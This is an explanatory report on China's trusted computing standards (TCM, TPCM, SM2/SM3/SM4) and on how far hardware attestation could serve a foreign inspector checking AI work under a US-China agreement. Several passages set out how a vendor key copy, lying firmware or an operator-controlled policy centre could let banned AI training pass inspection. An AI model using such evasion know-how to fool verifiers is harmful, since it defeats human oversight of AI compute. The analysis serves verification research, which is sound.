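# Chinese trusted computing standards and enclaves as a root of trust for a foreign verifier

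## What is a root of trust, and why would China want its own?

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer show someone elsewhere what it is and which software it has loaded. Most descriptions start from American products, but China has built a counterpart with its own standards for security chips, its own national cryptographic algorithms, and processors from companies such as Hygon and Huawei. Every such system depends on a root of trust, which is the component and signing key that underlie all later security claims about a machine. An outsider must accept the root of trust without proof. The company that makes the chip usually controls the key, which matters much more to a foreign government than to most customers.

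Suppose the United States and China had signed an agreement limiting some kinds of AI work, and a US inspector wanted to know which program was running on a server in a Chinese data centre. The inspector is the verifier, and China is the inspected state. She could ask the operator, who may lie, or look at a screen that the operator controls. Trusted computing would also let her request a signed report from the chip.

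### One report, from the chip to the inspector

The report contains a hash of the program rather than the program itself, which may be large and secret. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in many common designs and in China's SM3. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Finding a second program that matches a given 256-bit hash would take about 2^256 attempts if the function has no weakness, so the inspector can treat the hash as a fingerprint. She still needs a reference hash to compare it with. One way to get one is to take source code that both sides have reviewed, compile it on her own machine and hash the result, which works only if the compiler produces identical output each time. If she has never seen the program, its hash shows only that it is not on her list.

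Anyone can type a hash into a message, so the chip signs the message to show that the hash came from it. A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The chip keeps the private key $d$ secret, and anyone can have the public key $Q$. The chip computes a signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(d, m)$ from a message $m$, and the inspector runs $\mathrm{Verify}(Q, m, s)$, which returns yes or no. Nobody without $d$ has a practical way to produce an $s$ that passes, and changing even one bit of $m$ makes the check fail. China's SM2 standard includes such a scheme.

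The hash has to come from somewhere inside the machine. A server starts in stages: a small piece of boot code loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system's loader, and so on up to the program that interests the inspector. At each stage the code already running hashes the next piece before handing over control. This recorded hash is a measurement. In the usual design the security chip keeps measurements in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

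$$R_{new} = H(R_{old} \,\|\, H(\text{next component}))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Since each value folds in the one before it, a malicious component that loads late cannot erase the trace of its own loading. The machine also keeps a log of what it loaded. The inspector replays the log from the register's starting value and checks that she arrives at the same $R$. The very first piece of code is the exception, because nothing ran earlier that could measure it. The manufacturer fixes it in the chip, and everyone takes it on faith. That code and the signing key together make up the root of trust.

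Measurement records which code loads but doesn't block any of it. Under secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next one and refuses to run code that fails the check. The manufacturer puts the public key for the first check, or a hash of it, in the silicon. Whoever holds the matching private key therefore decides which firmware the machine will accept, often for as long as the machine exists. The inspector never sees secure boot at work, but she depends on it because it is supposed to guarantee that the firmware writing her report is the vendor's and not the operator's.

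She now has signed measurements and a public key that verifies them, but the key could belong to a different computer. Vendors address this with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. In a typical certificate chain, the vendor's root key signs a certificate for a product-line key, the product-line key signs one for the key inside an individual chip, and the chip's key signs the report. The inspector starts with the root public key, which she got from the vendor beforehand, and checks each signature in turn. She also checks the vendor's list of revoked keys. The vendor signs the root key's certificate with the root key itself, because there is no higher key in the chain.

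Attestation combines these pieces. The inspector sends the machine a nonce, a random number she has never used before. The chip's security firmware puts the nonce, the measurements and usually its own version number into one message, signs it and sends it back. The inspector checks the certificate chain, then the signature, then that the nonce is hers, and then compares the measurements with her reference values. If the operator sends an old report, saved when the machine was running approved software, it will have the wrong nonce. A new nonce gets her a report only on the machine's present state, so to find out what ran in March, she needs reports that the chip signed in March, over nonces that she or somebody she relies on issued at the time.

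In modern data centres, the report often covers only one protected area of the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is an isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data from everything else on the machine. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, a memory encryption engine encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A confidential virtual machine applies the same idea to an entire virtual computer with its own operating system, so the host's software cannot read its memory. RAND's list of commercial products includes products from AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm and Amazon, but none from a Chinese company.

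*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the commercial use that shaped these designs. A company encrypts its AI model, rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud provider, and releases the decryption key only after the machine's attestation has satisfied the company's policy. According to the draft, this protects the model from the provider's own privileged software when the provider has patched the platform and attestation has confirmed the configuration. The customer distrusts the cloud provider but relies on a chipmaker that has no particular reason to help the provider cheat. An inspector in China might find that both the operator and the chipmaker answer to the government she is checking.

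### What the signature leaves open

When every check passes, the inspector knows that somebody holding the chip's private key signed the message after she sent her nonce, and that nobody has altered it since. These are strong results, and she can examine the mathematics behind them herself. But the checks don't establish whether the key holder told the truth or whether the chip behaves as its documentation describes.

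A false report could pass in several ways. If the vendor kept a copy of the chip's private key at the factory, one of its engineers could write the expected measurements into a message, add the inspector's nonce and sign the result on a laptop while the server ran something else. The vendor could also issue a certificate for a key that was never inside any chip, or ship firmware that reports the agreed hash whatever it has loaded. Secure boot would accept that firmware because the vendor's signature on it is genuine. An attacker who extracted the key from a single chip could forge that chip's reports without the vendor's help. In all these cases, the inspector could not tell the false report from an honest chip's report, however carefully she checked the signature.

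Bartock and colleagues define a "trusted" element as one that another element relies on to meet critical requirements, and a "trustworthy" element as one that deserves such reliance. By that definition, the vendor's root key is trusted as soon as the inspector uses it. Showing that the key is trustworthy requires other evidence, such as an examination of the design, the factory or samples of the chip.

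The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* takes much the same view. It argues that hardware checks between geopolitical rivals would require components that can detect and respond to tampering, as well as multilateral audits of hardware and software to build confidence that there are no secret backdoors. It accepts that confidential computing already allows some useful checks, such as running code that both sides have reviewed on inputs that each side keeps private, but doubts that this confidentiality would hold against every state. Expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware verification fit for use between states range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

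### The H20 dispute and the case for a domestic root

China faces the same problem as a buyer of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that any backdoor existed. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China, so commercial and political motives may well have played a part. The regulator's allegation does not establish that a backdoor exists, but Chinese customers have no easy way to check Nvidia's denial.

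The regulator could point to the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025, partly in response to smuggling. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately downgraded chips had reached China through grey markets. As introduced, the bill would require, within 180 days, a way to verify the location of exported high-performance AI chips. The Departments of Commerce and Defense would then study further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper features or throttling of a chip's functions, and the government could mandate these within two years. The draft contains no language suggesting a mandatory kill switch, and it prohibits features that would disable a chip "without due process", though that process would be American.

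A location check is a form of attestation. In one version, the exporter would run a network of landmark servers, which CSIS estimates would take 100 to 500 machines and cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Critics object that proxies and artificial delays could fool the system, especially where a state controls the network. Delay alone can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the objection is stronger against pinpointing a chip than against setting an upper limit on its distance. That limit assumes the chip itself answered. If someone has extracted its signing key, a computer near the landmark can answer in its place, and CSIS notes that the draft does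 not specify how to verify location once an attacker has compromised the trusted execution environment.

The American proposal would place a US company's root of trust inside machines on Chinese soil and have it report to the exporter, which would have to tell the US government about credible signs of diversion. China would have reason to object even if no H20 ever sold contained a backdoor. A precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for consumer products that the US National Security Agency backed in the 1990s and whose keys the government could obtain. According to CSIS, European and Asian firms responded by selling alternatives that they promoted on grounds of privacy and sovereignty.

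Americans distrust Chinese vendors for similar reasons. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, which makes it hard for a Chinese chipmaker to promise a foreign government that it would refuse an order from the Chinese government. A company's record also matters. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If that is true, a firm that might one day sign attestations has already disguised its dealings in the chips that an AI agreement would count.

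A domestic root of trust removes one of China's two worries. With the top key in Chinese hands, no American company can decide which firmware a Chinese server accepts or revoke the certificates the server uses to identify itself. Supply trends also favour Chinese hardware. CSIS observes that Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, "as they try to build out their own chip stack". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks and new US limits, issued the same week, on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If these trends continue, a foreign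 inspector visiting a Chinese data centre will increasingly find hardware whose certificate chain ends at a Chinese company, and the Chinese control that reassures Beijing would trouble the inspector.

No public agreement between the United States and China yet uses attestation hardware, Chinese or American, to verify anything about AI. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House calls "super intelligence") and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).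 UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

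## How do China's trusted computing standards work?

China's trusted computing standards centre on two pieces of hardware. The Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), China's counterpart to the international standard Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is a small security chip that stores keys and measurements. The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) starts before a server's main processor, checks the firmware the processor is about to run, and can stop the machine if the check fails. An inspector in a Chinese data centre might find a TCM, a TPCM that relies on a TCM, or an ordinary TPM, and each would give her different evidence.

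### Why China left the TPM path

The TPM comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. Its second version became an international standard in 2015, and the Trusted Computing Group puts the number of systems with a TPM in the billions. China had already chosen another route by then. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, China set up a working group on trusted computing cryptography in 2006 because of security concerns, and wanted a system built on its own intellectual property. In December 2007 the government's cryptography regulator published the first TCM specification. (English translations call this regulator the State Cryptography Administration, the National Cryptography Administration or OSCCA.)

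Trade policy also favoured Chinese-owned suppliers. In 2007 the regulator began to treat TPMs as core encryption products, which foreign-owned companies could no longer make or sell in China, according to *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, an entry in ECIPE's trade database. Sun, Hong and Wang (2021), engineers at the trusted computing company Beijing Huatech, later explained the security motive in *基于TPCM可信根的主动免疫控制系统防护设计*, calling dependence on core technology that others control the first problem of cybersecurity.

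The regulator proposed the main TCM standard, GM/T 0011. The State Cryptography Administration's foreword to the 2012 edition lists Legend Holdings, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute and a university of the People's Liberation Army among the drafters. A wider group drafted the 2022 revision of a parallel national standard, GB/T 29829. The foreword to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform for trusted computing* (2022) lists Lenovo, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The police and the companies that an inspector would be checking therefore helped write the rules for the chip.

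### Keys, registers and reports in the TCM

The current edition of GM/T 0011, the State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing* (2023), divides the root of trust into three functions. The root of trust for measurement is the first code that the processor executes after a reset. This code is outside the trusted cryptography module (TCM), and the standard relies on its producer to ensure that it is correct. The root of trust for storage is the TCM's protected memory, which holds the measurements. The root of trust for reporting signs selected contents of that memory for an outsider.

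Each TCM has an endorsement key, an SM2 key pair that identifies the chip. A "trusted party" signs a certificate for it before anyone uses the machine, so that one certificate corresponds to one chip. The TCM signs measurements with separate attestation keys, which it generates under the endorsement key's authorisation. A third-party certificate authority can issue a certificate for an attestation key after asking for evidence that the key resides in a genuine TCM. One chip can have many attestation keys, so an inspector counting machines from their signed reports would also need the endorsement certificates to avoid counting the same server several times.

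The standard guards against an operator writing a false report and asking the TCM to sign it as ordinary data. The TCM puts a special value at the start of every report it composes. Before it signs an externally supplied hash with an attestation key, the caller must supply a ticket showing that the hashed message does not start with that value.

The standard's wording on where keys come from matters to a foreign verifier. Attestation keys and the storage master key, which protects the user's other keys, must originate inside the TCM. Under the standard, the manufacturer generates the endorsement key, and nobody may export it from the chip. A manufacturer could arguably meet both conditions by generating the key on factory equipment and loading it into the chip, and still have a copy. It could then use that copy to obtain a certificate for an attestation key outside any TCM.

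Measurements go into platform configuration registers. The formula for updating them in GM/T 0012, the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), is the same one the inspector used earlier to replay a log. The platform must log who measured what, the register's value before and after, and the time. Anyone may read the registers, but a verifier who wants proof gets the values signed with an attestation key and can check them against the log. A reset returns the registers to their starting state, so they hold only measurements made since the machine last started.

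### How the TCM compares with TPM 2.0

A programmer who knows TPM 2.0 would find most of this familiar. Commands that begin with "TPM2_" in the international standard begin with "TCM2_" in the Chinese one, and the command chapters of GB/T 29829 follow almost the same order as those of the TPM specification. The 2012 edition of GM/T 0011 was less similar, with a different software interface and its own names for keys. The 2022 revision of GB/T 29829 removed the old service interface and added the present set of commands. Its introduction refers to work on Chinese algorithms and trusted computing in ISO standards.

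| Function | TCM | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip | SM2 endorsement key with a certificate | Endorsement key, usually RSA or a Western elliptic curve, normally with a certificate |
| Signing of reports | Attestation keys that the chip generates | Attestation keys that the chip generates |
| Measurements | Registers that software extends with SM3 | Registers that software usually extends with SHA-256; SM3 is optional |
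| Protection of stored keys | Storage master key, with SM4 for encryption | Storage root key, usually with AES; SM4 is optional |
| Access control | Authorisation policies and limits on password guessing | Authorisation policies and limits on password guessing |
| First measurement | Code outside the chip | Code outside the chip |
| Response to a bad measurement | The chip records it; other software must act | The chip records it; other software must act |

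The optional entries exist because the Trusted Computing Group accepted SM2, SM3 and SM4 into TPM 2.0, according to *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015). Li and Liu, who worked for the testing company atsec, matched the algorithms with ECDSA P-256, SHA-256 and AES-128 respectively. The key and output sizes are the same, but that alone does not show equal strength. According to PUFsecurity, a chip security company, TPM makers can add the Chinese algorithms to satisfy regional rules. The international standard leaves the choice of algorithm open. Its scope, published by BSI, excludes guidance on which algorithm suits which use, and it sets no level of assurance.

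A chip can thus be a standard TPM that computes SM3 hashes and comes from a Chinese factory. The inspector cannot tell whose root of trust it uses from the command set or the algorithm. She has to trace the endorsement certificate back to its root certificate and find out who holds the root's private key.

### A component that starts first

In both designs the first measurement comes from code outside the security chip, usually in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. An attacker who rewrites that code can make it send the hash of the original BIOS, and the chip will record it. *Credible platform module and active measurement method thereof*, a Chinese patent listed on Patsnap, gives this weakness as the reason for a new design. The design moves the root of measurement into the security module, which the patent calls a Trusted Platform Control Module to reflect its control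 function.

The national standard for the TPCM, GB/T 40650, was issued in October 2021 and took effect in May 2022. *Information security technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2021) defines the TPCM as a combination of hardware, firmware and software that runs in parallel with the host computer and provides "active measurement" and "active control". Its promoters call the wider scheme trusted computing 3.0 and often compare it to an immune system. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a version that controls the processor's power supply, so the processor cannot run until the TPCM has measured its environment. Two of the paper's authors, Huang Jianhui and Zhang Jianbiao, also helped to draft GB/T 40650. The basic idea is also used outside China, for example in Google's Titan chip, which checks a server's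 boot firmware before the processor starts.

In trusted computing 3.0, the TPCM collects data from the host, enforces decisions, and uses a TCM for cryptography. The trusted software base, a set of programs running on the TPCM, compares the collected data with a policy. Small programs called agents run in the host's firmware and operating system and send data to the trusted software base. A trusted management centre, usually a separate system that manages many servers, writes the policy and supplies the reference hashes.

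The clearest public account of the boot sequence is 中关村可信计算产业联盟's *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范* (2025), a specification from the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance that Huawei helped to draft. It places the TPCM in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own processor and power. Administrators use a BMC to monitor the server and restart it remotely. The BMC is normally the first part of the server to receive power, which makes it a natural place for a component that has to start first. A boot then goes as follows:

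1. The BMC powers on. A separate core inside it starts the TPCM's firmware under that firmware's own protection.
2. The TPCM measures the BMC's boot program and operating system, and then the trusted software base.
3. While the main processor is still waiting, the TPCM measures the BIOS with help from the TCM. If the result matches the reference value from the management centre, the processor can start.
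4. An agent in the BIOS sends the TPCM a measurement of the next boot program and gets a verdict.
5. That program's agent does the same for the operating system's kernel.
6. Once the kernel is running, an agent inside it helps the trusted software base to check applications.

The BIOS check is the main advance over a TPM, because the TPCM gets its evidence without relying on the software under test. Later stages depend more on the host. In the sample interface that the alliance attaches to its specification, the host's boot program sends a message containing the type of file, its version and a finished hash. A second message returns 0 for success or 1 for failure. In this exchange, the TPCM relies on the boot program to hash the kernel. The justification is that an earlier stage measured the boot program, and TPM systems rely on the same reasoning. The specification also gives the TPCM bus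 access to the host's memory, which an implementation could use to make its own checks.

Suppose an administrator tries to load an unapproved driver on a running server. The agent in the operating system intercepts the request, collects the relevant code and data, and passes them to the TPCM. The TPCM forwards them to the trusted software base, which finds no match in its policy. The TPCM then blocks the driver and can report the event to the management centre. Since an attacker who controls the kernel might alter the agent, the trusted software base has to measure the agent as well. That makes an attack harder, but the runtime check still begins with a program on the machine being checked.

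### Huawei's version on Kunpeng servers

Huawei sells this design for servers with its Kunpeng processors, which use the Arm instruction set. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a BMC chip in which one core runs the security firmware and another does ordinary management work. The BMC permanently stores the code for the first measurement, and a dedicated TCM chip supplies the Chinese algorithms. Huawei claims that this design prevents an attacker from tampering with firmware in the hundreds of milliseconds between the start of the BMC and the start of the main processor.

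If a program breaks the policy or is not on the list of approved software, the TPCM can stop the process, disable processor cores or force the server to reboot, whereas a TPM only keeps a record. Huawei also reports that the product has an enhanced-level certification under the trusted computing 3.0 scheme. Because this is the vendor's own statement about a Chinese certificate, a foreign verifier would want to see the test report.

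Documentation from openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started, suggests that the product is narrower than its marketing implies. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* lists one supported server, the TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one model of BMC card. HTTC (Beijing Huatech, where Sun and colleagues work) supplies the runtime agent, and another outside vendor supplies the management centre. The inspector would therefore rely on Huawei for the processor and the BMC, a chipmaker for the TCM, HTTC for the agent and another vendor's software for the policy.

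Huawei's tools for remote attestation began with the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022) describes an attestation service for Kunpeng servers that builds on "the mature TPM root of trust". The service could then attest whole servers and, partly, containers, while support for the TCM and TPCM was planned for "the next few years". At least in Huawei's open-source software, the TPCM was more advanced at protecting its own machine than at proving that machine's state to outsiders. In principle, it can do both. Xia (2021), in *基于TPCM可信根的可信网络连接设计与实现*, built a system in which the TPCM signs its measurements so that another computer can check them before accepting a connection.

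### Who writes the policy

Unlike a TPM, a TPCM returns a verdict that depends on reference values from the management centre. This suits a bank, which runs the management centre and wants to control its own servers, but in arms control the party under inspection will probably run the centre.

Suppose an agreement bans a certain training program. The operator adds the program's hash to the approved list at the management centre, which sends the new list to every server. When someone starts the program, the TPCM measures it correctly, finds a match and lets it run. The banned program runs without any attack, and every component follows the standard. An inspector who relied on a signed statement that the server was in a "trusted" state would learn only that it was running software its operator had approved.

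She should ask instead for the underlying measurements, with the event log and a signature from the TCM, and compare them with her own reference values. She also needs the policy, because it determines which files the TPCM checks at runtime. If the policy omits a directory, programs in it may leave no trace in the log. To address this, the TPCM could hash its current policy and reference list and include that hash in each signed report, so that she could detect a change between two inspections. The alliance's BMC specification does not require this. She would also need to know that the TPCM stayed enabled throughout, because GB/T 40650 allows a disabled state in which the module accepts only queries and a command to re-enable it.

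The two governments could go further and share control of the management centre, so that no policy took effect without both signatures. The TPCM could then enforce an agreement as well as report on it, by refusing to run software not on a list approved by both sides. China would probably resist, because whoever controls the management centre can shut down processor cores, which would revive the fear of remote disabling from the H20 dispute. A right to read policies without changing them would be easier to grant. Under either arrangement, the inspector would still depend on the BMC's firmware to apply the policy she has read.

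### Who has to use the standards

Chinese law requires some organisations to use approved cryptography, which is a broader duty than installing a TCM. The Cryptography Law took effect on 1 January 2020. NPC Observer's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) names the cryptography regulator as its principal drafter. Article 27, in China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), obliges operators of critical information infrastructure to protect it with commercial cryptography where other laws and regulations require it. Commercial cryptography is cryptography for information that is not a state secret.

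The State Council defined critical information infrastructure in regulations that took effect in September 2021 (translated in DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations*, 2021). ZoTrus, a Shenzhen security company, lists the sectors in Article 2 as communications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, electronic government and the defence industry. Other systems count if their failure could seriously harm national security or public welfare. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on Management of Use of Commercial Encryption in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a newer order, in force since 1 August 2025, on how the cryptography regulator, the internet regulator and the police supervise the use of commercial encryption in this infrastructure. Under the order's Chinese text, the departments in charge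 of each sector must report to all three by 31 March every year. The order covers infrastructure that the authorities have formally identified as critical, so it would apply to an AI company's data centre only after such a decision.

The graded cybersecurity protection scheme sorts information systems into five levels, and critical infrastructure must be at level three or above. ECIPE reports that under the scheme's early form, from 2007, systems at level three and above excluded foreign products and used key components with Chinese intellectual property. The scheme's 2019 standards contain provisions on "trusted verification", meaning checks of software against a root of trust, and these have given TPCM vendors a market. But GB/T 29829 and GB/T 40650 are recommended national standards, as the "T" in their numbers indicates, so a buyer has to follow them only where a law, contract or procurement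 rule makes them binding.

An early draft of GB/T 29244, a security standard for printers and copiers, made the TCM mandatory. Foreign suppliers objected in 2023 that replacing the TPM in their better machines would cost too much. According to SESEC, the final version of September 2024 made the TCM optional.

Certification has opened up somewhat, though it remains under Chinese authority. When Li and Liu described the system in 2015, the regulator tested products, certified them and supervised their sale, without independent laboratories. An applicant presented the product to a panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside the regulator, and normally had an answer in four days. The list of certified products then had 1,322 entries. The Cryptography Law now refers to "qualified testing and certification bodies" and requires their approval before certain products can be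 sold. TCMs also have their own conformance standard, GM/T 0013, *Trusted Computing Trusted Cryptographic Module Interface* (2021). A conformance test shows that a chip responds to commands correctly, but it is poor evidence on whether the manufacturer kept a copy of a key.

Evidence on deployment is indirect. Lenovo's *Enable TPM*, a page from a server manual, states that the built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China and that customers there can add either a TCM or a TPM on a separate card. For another model, Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* lists a TCM or a TPM from the Chinese maker NationZ. For a server that supports only TPM 2.0, a third Lenovo page lists a TPM 2.0 card for mainland customers and does not mention the TCM, so even a company that helped to write the TCM standard sells some servers in China without offering the chip.

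The TPCM has reached fewer products, and its form still varies. openEuler's documentation allows for cards, separate chips and blocks within a larger chip, and *基于安全固态硬盘的TPCM关键技术研究及实现* (刘, 曾 and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting one in a solid-state drive. A plan to revise the national standard for trusted servers was announced in July 2025 and is listed as under deliberation in Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025). An agreement that relied on TPCMs would probably have to specify server models and firmware versions, since an inspector could infer little from conformity with GB/T 40650 alone about where the module sits or which parts of the host it can reach.

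## How well tested are the SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms?

A TCM signs its reports with SM2 and SM3, so a serious flaw in either could let someone forge a report without extracting a key from the chip or getting the vendor's help. Nobody can prove outright that a practical hash function or cipher is secure. Cryptographers instead attack weakened versions, usually with fewer steps than the real algorithm, and track how close the attacks come to the full number of steps. China's cryptography regulator published SM4 in 2006, under the name SMS4, and SM2 and SM3 in 2010, so outsiders have had well over a decade to attack them.

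### How SM2 signs

SM2 works with points on an elliptic curve, which are the pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$ modulo a large prime $p$. A simple rule adds two points to give a third, and a computer can use it to calculate $dG$, the sum of $d$ copies of a point $G$, in well under a second even when $d$ has 256 bits. Finding $d$ from $G$ and $dG$ is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published an efficient way to solve it on an ordinary computer. The SM2 standard recommends values for $p$, $a$, $b$, $G$ and the prime $n$ for which $nG$ is the curve's zero point. The chip's private key is a random number $d$, and its public key is $Q = dG$.

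To sign a message $M$, the chip does the following:

1. It computes $Z$, a hash of the signer's identity, the curve's constants and the public key, and then $e = \mathrm{SM3}(Z \,\|\, M)$.
2. It picks a new random number $k$ and computes the point $(x_1, y_1) = kG$.
3. It computes $r = e + x_1 \bmod n$.
4. It computes $s = (1+d)^{-1}(k - rd) \bmod n$ and sends the pair $(r, s)$.

The inspector computes $e$ herself from the message. She adds $t = r + s \bmod n$, computes the point $(x_1', y_1') = sG + tQ$, and accepts the signature if $e + x_1' \bmod n$ equals $r$. Multiplying out step 4 shows why an honest signature passes. It gives $s + sd = k - rd$, and therefore $k = s + (r+s)d$. Then

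$$sG + tQ = sG + (r+s)\,dG = \big(s + (r+s)d\big)G = kG.$$

She has arrived at the chip's point $kG$ without knowing $k$ or $d$, so her $x_1'$ matches the chip's $x_1$.

ECDSA, the American counterpart, uses a different formula for $s$ but depends on the same hard problem. The best public method against a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about $2^{128}$ point additions, whether the curve is SM2's or P-256, the most common American one. In 2009 a team solved the problem on a 112-bit curve in roughly six months, using about 200 game consoles. Every two extra bits double the work, so a 256-bit curve is about $2^{72}$ times harder. Most doubts about SM2 concern the choice of curve rather than these equations.

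### SM3 and the SHA-256 record

SM3 closely resembles the American hash function SHA-256. As *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) explains, SHA-256 cuts a message into 512-bit blocks and mixes each one into a 256-bit running value in 64 steps. The running value after the last block is the hash. SM3 has the same block size, output size and number of steps, but each step uses two words derived from the message instead of one. Its lead designer, Wang Xiaoyun, was already famous for breaking the older hash function MD5 and finding the first serious attack on SHA-1.

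| | SM3 | SHA-256 | SM4 | AES-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hashing | Hashing | Encryption | Encryption |
| Block | 512 bits | 512 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Output or key | 256-bit hash | 256-bit hash | 128-bit key | 128-bit key |
| Steps or rounds | 64 | 64 | 32 | 10 |
| Newly computed each time | 2 of 8 words | 2 of 8 words | 1 of 4 words | The whole block |

An inspector also needs SM3 to resist collisions, which are pairs of different programs with the same hash. An operator who writes the program that the inspector reviews could prepare a harmless version and a banned version with the same hash, submit the harmless one and run the other. Finding a collision takes only about $2^{128}$ attempts, far fewer than the $2^{256}$ needed to match a given hash.

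By 2013 cryptanalysts had produced a practical collision for SM3 cut to 20 of its 64 steps, and one for 24 steps if the attacker may also choose the function's starting values. Attacks that look for an input with a given hash reached somewhat more steps. *Preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on step-reduced SM3 hash function* (Wang and Shen, 2013) describes an attack on 30 steps, and a weaker form that reaches 32. These attacks still took close to as much work as trial and error. Another 30-step attack, for example, needs about $2^{249}$ operations.

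The attack that covers the most steps of SM3 is a boomerang distinguisher, which looks for four inputs whose outputs cancel in a pattern that would be much harder to find in a random function. *Improved Boomerang Attacks on Round-Reduced SM3 and BLAKE-256* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2013) extends this attack to 37 steps with a complexity of $2^{192}$. It also reduces the complexity of attacking 35 steps from $2^{117.1}$ to $2^{33.6}$. But a distinguisher doesn't give the attacker two programs with the same hash. Wang Xiaoyun, who designed SM3, co-wrote the paper.

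SHA-256 has had more attention. The best collision attack on it covered 31 steps from 2013 until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used automated search tools to develop a theoretical attack on 37. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first practical collision attack on 35 steps. The same paper also tries 38 steps, but the probability of success was too low to be useful.

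SHA-256 still has a margin of 27 steps against collisions. On paper SM3 has a wider one, 44 steps, but its figures date from 2013 or earlier, before the new search tools. Wang Gaoli worked on both of the 2013 SM3 papers above and on the 35-step attack on SHA-256. It would not be surprising if the same tools extended SM3 collisions well past 20 steps, but reaching all 64 would be much harder.

### How close attackers have come to SM4

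SM4 splits a 128-bit block into four 32-bit words and computes one new word in each round:

$$X_{i+4} = X_i \oplus L\big(S(X_{i+1} \oplus X_{i+2} \oplus X_{i+3} \oplus k_i)\big)$$

Here $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR and $k_i$ is a subkey derived from the main key. $S$ replaces each byte using a fixed table of 256 entries, and $L$ spreads the result across the word. After 32 rounds, the last four words, in reverse order, are the encrypted block. AES transforms the whole block in each round, so it needs a separate inverse table for decryption. SM4 decrypts with the same circuit and the subkeys in reverse order, as *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* (2020) points out.

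The strongest attacks on SM4 reach 23 of its 32 rounds. One type uses linear cryptanalysis, in which the attacker finds a set of input, output and key bits whose XOR is 0 slightly more or less than half the time, then collects enough encrypted blocks to detect the imbalance. Liu and Chen (2013) found such a relation across 19 rounds, with a bias of $2^{-62.27}$. The number of blocks needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, about $2^{124.5}$ here, and the 23-round attack needs about four times that many. That is more than a third of the $2^{128}$ possible blocks, all encrypted under the same key.

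*Linear cryptanalysis of the SM4 block cipher algorithm* (Liu, 2024) lists how much work earlier attacks take and adds two small improvements. One unit of work is roughly one encryption, and trying every key would take $2^{128}$ units.

| Attack on 23 rounds of SM4 | Blocks needed | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, 2011 | $2^{118}$ | $2^{126.7}$ |
| Multidimensional linear, 2011 | $2^{126.6}$ | $2^{127.4}$ |
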